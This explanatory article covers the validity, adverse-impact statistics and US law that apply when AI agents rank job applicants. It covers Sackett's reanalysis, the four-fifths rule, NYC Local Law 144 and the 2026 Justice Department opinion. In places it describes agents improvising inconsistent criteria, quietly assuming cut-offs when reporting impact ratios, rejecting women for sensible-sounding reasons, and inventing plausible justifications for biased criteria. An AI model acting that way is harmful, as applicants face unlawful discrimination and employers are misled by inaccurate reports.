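The correlation in a study is often lower than the one the employer wants to know, partly because employers only see the performance of people they hired. If a company hires only applicants with high scores, its employees' scores will be close together and will predict little about who does best among them, an effect called range restriction. Similarly, height doesn't help much to predict who is the best player in a professional basketball team, because nearly everyone in the team is tall.

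Performance ratings are also unreliable. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and this noise makes the measured relationship between a ranking and job performance weaker than the true one.

Researchers can correct for both problems, but the corrections depend on assumptions. Suppose a study finds r = 0.25, and two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at 0.6. Dividing 0.25 by √0.6 gives a corrected r of 0.32. For range restriction, a standard formula is Ur/√(1 + r²(U² − 1)), where U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. If the employees' scores vary only 60% as much as the applicants', U is 1.67 and the formula raises r from 0.32 to 0.49. If both groups vary equally, U is 1 and r stays at 0.32.

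So the same data could mean that either 60% or 66% of the top half will be above-average performers. The right figure depends on the scores of rejected applicants, which the researchers may never have seen.

### What the meta-analyses found

Disagreement over this correction has changed the standard figures for nearly every selection method. For over two decades, most people took those figures from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which summarised 85 years of research. It treated cognitive ability as the central predictor and reported how much each of the other methods added to an ability test. It corrected all its validity figures for both problems.

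In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier meta-analyses had often corrected far too much for range restriction. Many of the original studies were concurrent, using employees hired by other means. These employees' test scores probably vary almost as much as applicants' scores do, so the studies need little correction, yet the meta-analyses had applied large ones. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction in concurrent studies unless there are credible data on the applicants.

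| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, r | Sackett and colleagues, r | Top half who are above-average performers, on the later figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Conscientiousness (personality test) | 0.31 | 0.19 | 56% |

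In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. Such interviews may predict job performance better than ability tests do, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the field's American professional body. The disputed correction does not explain every drop in the table, because Sackett and colleagues also used newer meta-analyses for some methods. They still concluded in 2022 that selection procedures are useful, though considerably less predictive than psychologists had believed.

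Other researchers have disputed the new figures. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the case against correcting concurrent studies. Another critic objects that the reanalysis didn't account for job complexity, and considers it premature to downgrade cognitive ability. If employers had already screened out weak applicants using a method related to the test, a concurrent study would understate r, and leaving it uncorrected would also be a mistake. For many older studies, nobody has the data to tell whether this happened.

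An employer reading a ranking can mostly ignore the dispute over the 1998 figures. Even if those figures are right, scores from the best methods correlate with job performance at only about r = 0.5, and the applicant ranked first of 40 has only a 57% chance of outperforming the one ranked second.

These figures are also averages for established methods across many jobs, so they don't automatically apply to an agent. A vendor whose agent asks applicants questions in a chat window may call this a structured interview, but the 0.42 comes from interviews that people conducted and scored. The guidelines rule out assuming validity from a procedure's name, its publisher's reputation, sales literature or testimonials.

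### Pass marks and rankings

Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify a ranking. Under the Uniform Guidelines (29 CFR 1607.5(G)), if ranking people has a greater adverse impact than an appropriate pass mark would, the employer needs enough evidence of validity and usefulness to support the ranking itself.

Setting a pass mark implies that people below it would probably not do the job acceptably, whereas ranking people by score implies that every extra point makes someone a better choice. Suppose that payroll clerks need to be competent with spreadsheets. Applicants who score 30% on a spreadsheet test may well struggle in the job, but a score of 95% instead of 75% might only show that someone knows functions that payroll clerks never use.

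The Code of Federal Regulations permits an employer to rank people who score above the minimum on a procedure that rests on content evidence, if the employer can show that higher scores are likely to mean better performance. The procedure should also measure the parts of the job that separate better performers from adequate ones. The file with ten mistakes might meet this standard, since a clerk who finds nine is probably more useful than one who finds six.

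Pass marks also need a justification, and should normally match what the employer would expect of an acceptable worker. Albemarle simply adopted the national norm of 18 for the Wonderlic test, although some of its employees in fairly senior jobs scored as low as 8.

An employer with 40 applicants and one vacancy can't rely on a pass mark alone, because perhaps 15 people will pass. It could give those 15 a work sample test or a structured interview to get new information about them. An agent could help by reporting who meets each requirement and treating small differences in score as ties. Recruiters may find this list less satisfying than a numbered one, but it would be more accurate.

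### Agents that invent their own criteria

Validation requires a procedure that stays the same long enough to study. An agent told only to "rank these CVs" may weight experience most in one request and education most in the next, even when the job is the same. Applicants judged by different criteria have in effect taken different tests, whereas under the guidelines employers should administer and score selection procedures under standardised conditions.

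A study needs scores and performance measures for about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between them at the usual significance level. If each request leads to one hire, the employer would need about 85 requests that use the same criteria for comparable jobs. An agent that writes new criteria for every request gives the employer only one hire per set of criteria.

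Using someone else's study wouldn't help either. An employer may rely on outside criterion-related evidence if, among other conditions, the study concerns the same selection procedure and the jobs involve substantially the same major work behaviours. Nobody has studied criteria that the agent has just written.

Inconsistency also lowers validity directly. Suppose an agent's scores would correlate with job performance at r = 0.4 if they contained no random variation. If scores from two runs on the same CVs correlate at only 0.5, the validity of a single run falls to 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28. Averaging several runs would recover some of the loss, but only if the runs all measure the same thing.

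SIOP holds that AI-based assessments should meet the same standards as traditional employment tests. Under its guidance, an assessment should have job-related content, predict performance accurately, produce consistent scores and come with documentation of how the developers built and scored it. Lynn Clements of the consultancy Berkshire Associates gave employers similar advice in comments to SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, in August 2026. She said they should check whether validation studies, including those for AI systems, are current, job-specific and adequately documented, a check that improvised criteria are unlikely to pass.

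The most practical solution is to separate writing the criteria from applying them. The agent can draft criteria from a job analysis, and someone who knows the job can correct and approve them. The agent then applies the approved criteria to every applicant, while the employer keeps the criteria, instructions and model version unchanged. This could produce reasonable content evidence for a single vacancy, without waiting for 85 hires. If the employer later switches models, it would have to check that the scores still mean the same thing.

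A more ambitious study could validate the agent's whole method, including how it invents criteria. Researchers could have it rank applicants for hundreds of jobs and test whether, across all of them, higher-ranked people perform better. A good result would show that the method works on average, but not that it works for payroll clerks. *Albemarle* is a warning against applying one job's results to another. The guidelines leave room for new validation strategies once the psychological profession accepts them, so this approach may become acceptable.

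Either way, the study has to measure performance at work. An agent could reproduce a company's past choices perfectly and still predict nothing about performance, so checking whether it picks the same applicants as experienced recruiters isn't enough, even though that data is easy to get. The agent could also reproduce the company's prejudices, a risk that the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) raises about systems that learn from historical employment data.

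A small employer may find these demands excessive, since it has probably never validated its hiring methods. A recruiter who skims 40 CVs also changes criteria from day to day, and unstructured interviews correlate with job performance at only about 0.19. An agent may well do better. It is also easier to study than a recruiter, because an employer can rerun it on old applications. A company that has hired 200 clerks could fix the criteria in advance, give the agent their original CVs, and compare its scores with how the clerks performed. Range restriction would still affect the result, and the agent should have no internet access during the test, because it might otherwise find out who has since been promoted.

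## How is a ranking checked for unequal effects on groups?

A ranking can predict job performance reasonably well and still exclude women far more often than men. To check for this, employers compare each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants they select. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the US agency that enforces Title VII, publishes the Uniform Guidelines among its regulations. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a measured difference in selection that disadvantages a group.

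### A worked example

Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply, and an agent shortlists 36 of the men and 14 of the women.

- The men's selection rate is 36/120, or 30%.
- The women's selection rate is 14/80, or 17.5%.
- The impact ratio is 17.5/30, or 0.58.

This is well below 0.8. If the agent had shortlisted men and women at the same 25% rate, the list would have had 20 women, six more than it did.

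Chance could still explain some of the difference. If someone picked 50 of these 200 people at random, the women's impact ratio would fall below 0.8 about one time in five. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

The gap here is 12.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/w)), where p is the overall selection rate and m and w are the numbers of men and women. With p = 0.25, m = 120 and w = 80, it is 6.25 points. The gap is 2.0 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, slightly less than 5% of the time.

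Two standard errors is a common threshold for doubting that a gap between groups arose by chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about Mexican Americans on grand juries, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes random selection a doubtful explanation. Class actions often depend on statistically significant disparities, according to the Daily Report.

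The gap in this shortlist barely exceeds the threshold of two standard errors. If the agent had picked one more woman and one fewer man, the gap would have been 1.7 standard errors. A common correction for counting people in whole numbers also brings the actual gap below two. The 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.34 to 1.01. So the employer has good reason to examine the agent's criteria, but doesn't yet have strong evidence that they caused the gap.

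### Where the four-fifths rule misleads

The rule raises false alarms when there are few applicants. Suppose an agent shortlists 3 of 12 men (25%) and 1 of 8 women (12.5%), giving an impact ratio of 0.5. Shortlisting one more woman would raise the ratio to 1.0. But if the shortlist is limited to four people, no combination of men and women passes. Even with two of each, the rates would be 17% for men and 25% for women, a ratio of 0.67.

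The problem is worse with a single vacancy. Whoever gets the job, the other sex has a selection rate of zero, so the impact ratio is zero. An employer that applied the rule separately to each vacancy would find "adverse impact" every time both men and women applied and one of them was hired.

With many applicants, the rule can miss a real difference. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the agent passes 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the rule, but the gap is about seven standard errors, too large to credibly attribute to chance.

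| Applicants | Selection rates (men, women) | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors | Women missing, compared with equal rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 men, 8 women | 25%, 12.5% | 0.50 | 0.7 | fewer than 1 |
| 120 men, 80 women | 30%, 17.5% | 0.58 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 50%, 45% | 0.90 | 7.1 | 250 |

Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. The agencies may then look at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure in use elsewhere. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

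The word "practical" matters because a significance test doesn't measure how large a difference is. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 48.5% also differ significantly, although the impact ratio is 0.97. Overlooking a large difference because it isn't statistically significant is probably a more common mistake. An employer would need about 1,100 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 25% and 20%, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, so a small employer learns very little from finding no significant difference.

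The rule applies first to the hiring process as a whole. If the final result shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually won't examine the separate steps. But this policy only governs which cases they pursue. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a step that excludes one group. Modest differences also multiply across steps. If an agent filters CVs, scores a written test and then picks people to interview, and the women's impact ratio is 0.85 at each step, their overall ratio is about 0.61.

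The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use AI, but the agency removed it from its website in January 2025.

### A ranking has no single impact ratio

An employer can't calculate a selection rate from a ranking until it decides how far down the list to go, and the impact ratio depends heavily on that decision. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart:

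| Share of the higher-scoring group that passes | Share of the lower-scoring group that passes | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 0.24 |

The scores are the same in every row. The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out increasingly fast towards its upper end, so the same shift in the average removes a larger share of the people above the cutoff as the cutoff rises. This ranking satisfies the four-fifths rule only if more than about 81% of the higher-scoring group pass. Employers who rank people usually want to be much more selective than that.

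The four-fifths rule compares only success rates, and even the first row looks worse when judged by failure rates. In that row, the employer rejects 22% of the lower-scoring group and 10% of the higher-scoring one, so members of the lower-scoring group are more than twice as likely to fail.

An agent that reports a single impact ratio for its ranking has assumed a cut-off for interviews, perhaps without mentioning it. Reporting the ratio for several realistic numbers of interviews would be more useful, but with 40 applicants, all of these ratios would be too unstable to rely on.

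### Less discriminatory alternatives

An employer that finds adverse impact can look for a procedure that works about as well and excludes fewer people from the disadvantaged group. The EEOC's guidelines include this search in any validity study they call for. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The search also covers different ways of using the same procedure, such as replacing a strict ranking with a pass mark.

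Searching for less discriminatory alternatives also matters in court. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that a plaintiff can win by identifying one, even if the employer proves that its practice is job-related and necessary for the business.

Sometimes the search is easy. An agent ranking payroll clerks might deduct points for gaps in employment, which would exclude many women who took time off to raise children. If the gaps don't predict how well a clerk finds errors, dropping the criterion reduces the adverse impact without making the ranking less accurate.

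Unequal effects are harder to address when a criterion does predict performance. Psychologists call this the tension between validity and diversity. In their 2022 reanalysis of selection methods, Sackett and colleagues also reported average score gaps between white and Black applicants of about 0.8 standard deviations on cognitive ability tests and about 0.2 in structured interviews. The table combines those gaps with the reanalysis's validity figures, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the two methods have a correlation of 0.2.

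| Method | Correlation with job performance (r) | Gap in standard deviations | Impact ratio if 10% of white applicants pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Both, weighted equally | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

If an employer uses only one of the two, the interview is better than the test on both prediction and impact ratio. Adding the test to the interview improves prediction. Among people in the top half of the ranking, the share who turn out to be above-average performers rises from 64% to 66%. But the impact ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.27.

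Statistics can't settle whether two more good performers per hundred justify that fall, and the guidelines don't either. Their preference for the procedure with less impact applies only where validity is substantially equal, and they don't define "substantially". They also permit combining procedures into a "significantly more valid" one. An employer could argue that 0.47 is significantly better than 0.42, and a rejected applicant could argue that the two are practically the same.

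Agents could make the search much faster. Trying out a new interview takes months, whereas an agent can apply 20 sets of criteria to the same past applications in an afternoon. The employer can then compare how well each set predicts performance and what impact ratio it produces. Some sets will look good by luck, particularly if the past applications include only 80 women, so the employer should test the best set on applications not used in the search.

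### The ban on adjusting scores by group

A much quicker way to equalise selection rates is to adjust scores by group. In the example with two bell curves, adding half a standard deviation to every score in the lower-scoring group would bring the impact ratio to 1.0 at every cut-off. In the 1980s the US Employment Service did something similar with its General Aptitude Test Battery, a test for jobseekers. It converted each person's raw score into a percentile within their own racial or ethnic group, a practice known as race norming.

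Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

An employer may therefore drop an unnecessary criterion for everyone, even if it does so to reduce adverse impact, but it may not give one applicant extra points for being a woman. Section 106 also rules out some standard technical remedies in American hiring, such as setting a separate threshold for each group, which computer scientists have proposed as a way to make a model's decisions fairer.

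Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to rank 40 applicants and make sure half of the top ten are women. If the agent moves women up the list to comply, it has altered the results on the basis of sex. The recruiter might object that a CV score isn't an "employment related test", a term the Act doesn't define. This objection probably wouldn't help much, because Title VII's general ban on treating applicants differently by sex also covers this conduct. The agent could instead suggest reviewing the criteria before anyone sees a ranking. Discarding a ranking after seeing who came out on top creates a separate legal problem, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

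In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on similar grounds that the guidelines themselves are unlawful, because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations. The opinion does not bind courts, and Title VII is unchanged.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help decide whom to hire or promote. An employer using such a tool must get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results that includes the impact ratios, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

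The audit rules are in the department's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*. If a tool selects people or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates ordinary selection rates and impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", which the department defines as the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is then:

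> scoring rate of the category ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring category

This formula lets an auditor assess a score without knowing the employer's cut-off, but the median may be far from that cut-off. For example, if two groups of equal size have averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the city's formula gives an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer's cut-off passes only 10% of the higher-scoring group, the actual ratio is 0.63.

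The department illustrates the formula with an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have an impact ratio of 0.82 and white applicants 0.58. Among the combined categories, 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, so Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Chance could explain a ratio that low, because the example includes only 12 Asian women. It divides 168 people into 14 combined categories, an average of 12 in each. If every category had a true scoring rate of 50%, chance alone would typically put the highest observed rate at about 75% and the lowest at about 25%.

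The rule doesn't require a significance test, which would have detected this. It also doesn't set a minimum ratio or require a check of whether "culture fit" is relevant to the job. Under this rule, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, although it might be liable under other laws.

Auditors may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify the omission and report the category's numbers. In the department's other example, a CV screener, the only ratio below 0.8 is for the 17 Native American women, who are less than 1% of the applicants. Omitting such a small group is statistically reasonable, but a group that is always small would never get an impact ratio unless someone pooled results over several years or employers.

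Few employers have published audit reports or the required notices. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found public results from five companies. A larger search, *Null Compliance* (2024), covered 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13.

This doesn't prove that the others broke the law. Under the department's definitions, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can conclude that its recruiters don't rely on the score this heavily and publish nothing, and an outsider can't tell whether that conclusion is true.

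Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department.

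The department accepted most of the recommendations, including written procedures and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division in 2026, and that algorithmic decision-making is among the commissioner's early priorities. Employers are now more likely to be inspected, and they face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But the extra staff won't help much if employers can still place themselves outside the definition.

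A general-purpose agent can be covered by the law. The department's examples of covered output include a list of candidates ranked by how well their cover letters match the job description, which almost any agent can produce on request. The city allows auditors to use test data or historical data pooled from several employers. Both make sense for a product that scores everyone the same way, but last year's impact ratios are of little use for auditing an agent that improvises its criteria.

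### What an agent cannot compute

An agent that assesses one applicant at a time can't calculate a selection rate, because it has no data on how many others applied or how they fared. It may reject women for sensible-sounding reasons in hundreds of separate sessions, and someone would have to collect the results to detect the pattern, because no single session contains evidence of it.

Even if the agent sees all 200 applications at once, it also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. It could guess from names, but wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller. In the first example, where the true impact ratio was 0.58, an agent that misclassified 10% of the men and 10% of the women, at the same rate on and off the shortlist, would calculate about 0.66. Guessing race from names is usually harder than guessing sex, and it adds sensitive and possibly false information to an applicant's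 file.

An agent can test a single CV by changing the name from John to Mary and seeing whether the score changes. This detects a direct reaction to the name, but not the effect of a neutral criterion. An agent that penalises career breaks would give John and Mary the same low score for the same break, but women as a group would do worse because more women than men have taken one.

The agent can't check for unequal effects itself, but the employer can ask applicants for their sex and ethnicity on a voluntary form, keep the answers away from the agent, and have the agent log its criteria, scores and recommendations. An analyst can then combine the two sets of records every few months. Some applicants won't answer. In the department's CV-screening example, the ratios leave out 250 people, roughly one in eleven, whose sex or ethnicity was unknown. If those who decline to answer fare differently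 from the rest, the published ratios will be wrong.

American employers may soon have less of this data. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists separate plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and to end their requirement that employers keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC aimed to finish rescinding the guidelines in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The EEOC also wants to stop collecting the workforce reports that large employers have filed for 60 years, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). New York City takes its race and ethnicity categories from those reports.

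Ogletree Deakins warns employers who do keep the data that a large disparity they can't explain may also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, the kind the EEOC now prioritises. The firm therefore advises employers to have lawyers direct analyses of such disparities, so that legal privilege protects them. If an agent calculates an impact ratio unprompted and puts it in a chat with a recruiter, a rejected applicant's lawyer can probably demand to see it.

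## Can a ranking be unlawful if nobody meant to discriminate, and who answers for it?

Yes. In the United States, job applicants can sue over a neutral practice that has unequal effects, without proving that anyone intended them. This is called disparate-impact liability. The employer is liable for the practice, and a federal court in California has ruled that the company supplying the ranking software may be liable too. The federal government now opposes this kind of liability and has almost stopped enforcing it, but Congress hasn't repealed it.

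### The three steps of a case

Suppose a company that repairs lifts asks an AI agent to rank applicants for technician jobs, and the agent gives extra points to people who live near the depot. The neighbourhood is mostly white, so Black applicants end up lower on the list, although nobody mentioned race. Under Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, a case about those points has three steps:

1. The rejected applicant has to show that a particular practice, here the points for distance, causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
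2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The lift company might show that technicians on call must reach a trapped passenger within 30 minutes.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that has less impact and serves the employer's needs, if the employer refuses to adopt it. The company could ask all applicants whether they can get to the depot in time when they are on call.

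Congress wrote these steps into the statute in response to *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At the company's salmon canneries in Alaska, workers on the canning lines were mostly nonwhite, and those in other jobs were mostly white. The cannery workers relied on that contrast, but the Supreme Court held that it wasn't enough and that they had to identify the specific hiring practices behind it. The Court also made the employer's defence much easier. An employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

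The 1991 amendment reversed that second holding, so the employer now has to prove job-relatedness and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Congress kept the duty to identify a specific practice, but added an exception. A court may treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A language model that reads a CV and returns "71 out of 100" might well qualify, because probably nobody can work out how much the applicant's address lowered the score. If the AI agent kept a log of its criteria and their weights, the applicant would have to challenge a particular criterion.

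### Ricci v. DeStefano

An employer that sees a lopsided ranking may want to throw it away. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, did this with its fire department's 2003 promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. The ten candidates who scored high enough for immediate promotion were all white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

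In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was intentional discrimination. The city could have justified doing so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable. The low impact ratio wasn't enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams weren't job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, and it had no strong evidence of either.

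An employer using an AI agent can repeat New Haven's mistake in about a minute. If a recruiter sees few Black applicants in the top ten and tells the agent to try again with different criteria, the people who drop off the list have a claim much like the firefighters'. But the Court left employers free to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test, before anyone takes it. Testing criteria on old applications, where the outcome no longer affects anybody, is therefore much safer than revising a live ranking.

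The majority did not decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court would have to face that question sooner or later. He suggested the doctrine might survive as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The Justice Department has now adopted much of Scalia's view. The chair of the EEOC asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, concluded that they were not.

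Its argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which bars the government from discriminating by race and from pressing others to do so. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. If that difference can lead to an expensive lawsuit, an employer can protect itself most easily by choosing people by race so that the groups' results match. New Haven did roughly this, though it turned out to have no good reason to expect liability.

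The Supreme Court has acknowledged the danger. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which accepted disparate-impact claims about housing, it warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions". In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting-rights case, it limited liability to circumstances that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel would read Title VII in the same way, so that an unequal effect serves as evidence of probable intent. This would change what happens in the lift company's case:

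| Step | Established reading | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The applicant shows that the points for distance caused the disparity | The same, with a "robust" causality requirement from the first complaint onwards |
| Justification | The company persuades the court that living nearby matters for this job | It is enough that the points are rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, such as fewer late arrivals |
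| Alternative | Asking about response times has less impact and serves the company's needs | It must also be equally effective, including in cost, and if that is reasonably debatable, the company wins |

The second row makes the largest difference. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related, so an employer could be liable only for arbitrary practices "with no plausible job-relatedness."

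On this view the Uniform Guidelines are invalid because they require validation where the law requires only a plausible reason. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It also objects that the guidelines make employers look for the cause of a disparity, which is the plaintiff's job under the statute. It argues that an employer that finds this too expensive will be tempted to balance its workforce by race instead.

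Under the opinion, statistics can still help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination, and white or male applicants can bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as anyone else.

### The case against the opinion

On 1 July 2026 a group of former officials, including former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply, which is summarised in the law firm Husch Blackwell's alert *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The former officials argue that Title VII was never only about motive, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They also point out that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and that the majority had already found a way to reconcile the two kinds of discrimination claim. They add that *Callais* concerned the deliberate, race-based drawing of electoral districts,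 which is a very different setting from a hiring test.

The wording of the 1991 amendment is a serious obstacle for the Justice Department. A practice must be job-related "for the position in question", and a general presumption in favour of SAT scores takes no account of the position. Congress also stated that it was restoring the meaning "business necessity" had before *Wards Cove*. Even *Wards Cove*, which Congress thought too favourable to employers, required a practice to serve legitimate goals "in a significant way", a higher standard than "convenient".

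*Griggs* is an obstacle too. Duke Power required a high school diploma, one of the criteria that the Office of Legal Counsel presumes to be job-related. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court held that good intent would not make the requirement lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court did not base its decision on it.

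The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly raised the question and never answered it. The former officials say the Justice Department identified no evidence that disparate-impact law makes employers choose by race. New Haven is one real example. But New Haven lost its case, so employers now know that choosing by race can itself make them liable, which should discourage them from doing it. Neither side seems to have data on how often they still do.

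The former officials also see disparate-impact law as "one of the few legal guardrails" for automated hiring. If the Justice Department's reading prevailed, an employer could probably defend most criteria an AI agent invents, because language models are good at producing plausible reasons. The agent that favoured nearby applicants could generate a reason why short commutes help, and that might be enough if the reason only had to be plausible.

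### What is still in force

The opinion followed more than a year of federal retreat from disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, set the goal of eliminating it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

In September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close their disparate-impact investigations by the end of the month. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes the instruction as covering all such charges, but Paretti's *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) describes it as covering almost all charges based solely on disparate impact, which would leave open those that also allege intent. Seyfarth adds that the agency eliminated the roles of many of its statisticians and labour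 economists, so a future EEOC couldn't simply resume this work.

The federal personnel office (OPM) then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring regulations, in a rule that took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM stressed that federal agencies must still use job-related procedures based on sound job analysis, so the principle behind the guidelines remains. The EEOC has also revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, as Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reported.

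The guidelines themselves still appear to be in force, because the EEOC doesn't seem to have issued its planned rescission yet. The agency put the rescission on its list of final rules without inviting public comment, but ending the record-keeping duties requires a comment period. Ogletree Deakins notes that the EEOC says the rescission would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

Rescinding the guidelines would not end liability, because liability and the three steps come from Title VII itself, which only Congress or the courts can change. The EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only about procedure, records and reporting. The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The department told businesses that they could use tests that are generally related to performance "without fear" of violating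 Title VII merely because groups' results differ, but an employer that relied on this could still lose in court.

The rescission may leave employers worse off in one respect. The guidelines gave them an accepted method for proving that a procedure was job-related, and Ogletree Deakins says the rescission removes that safe harbour but leaves the liability in place. Judges may keep using the same validation principles, some of which the Supreme Court applied in *Albemarle*.

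A rejected applicant still has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. If the agency closes the charge, the applicant receives a notice and has 90 days to sue. But an applicant usually knows only their own result, whereas a federal investigator could demand every applicant's. Although the law hasn't changed, a violation is now much less likely to come to light.

### State law

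Several states have moved in the opposite direction, either by writing disparate impact into their own law or by regulating AI in hiring:

| State | Rule | In force since | Relevance to an AI ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Civil Rights Council regulations on automated-decision systems | 1 October 2025 | Apply state employment discrimination law to these systems and make employers keep the data for four years |
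| New Jersey | Division on Civil Rights rules on disparate impact | 15 December 2025 | Cover automated tools, in housing and credit as well as employment |
| New York | Amendment to the state Human Rights Law | December 2025 | Writes disparate-impact liability in employment into the statute |
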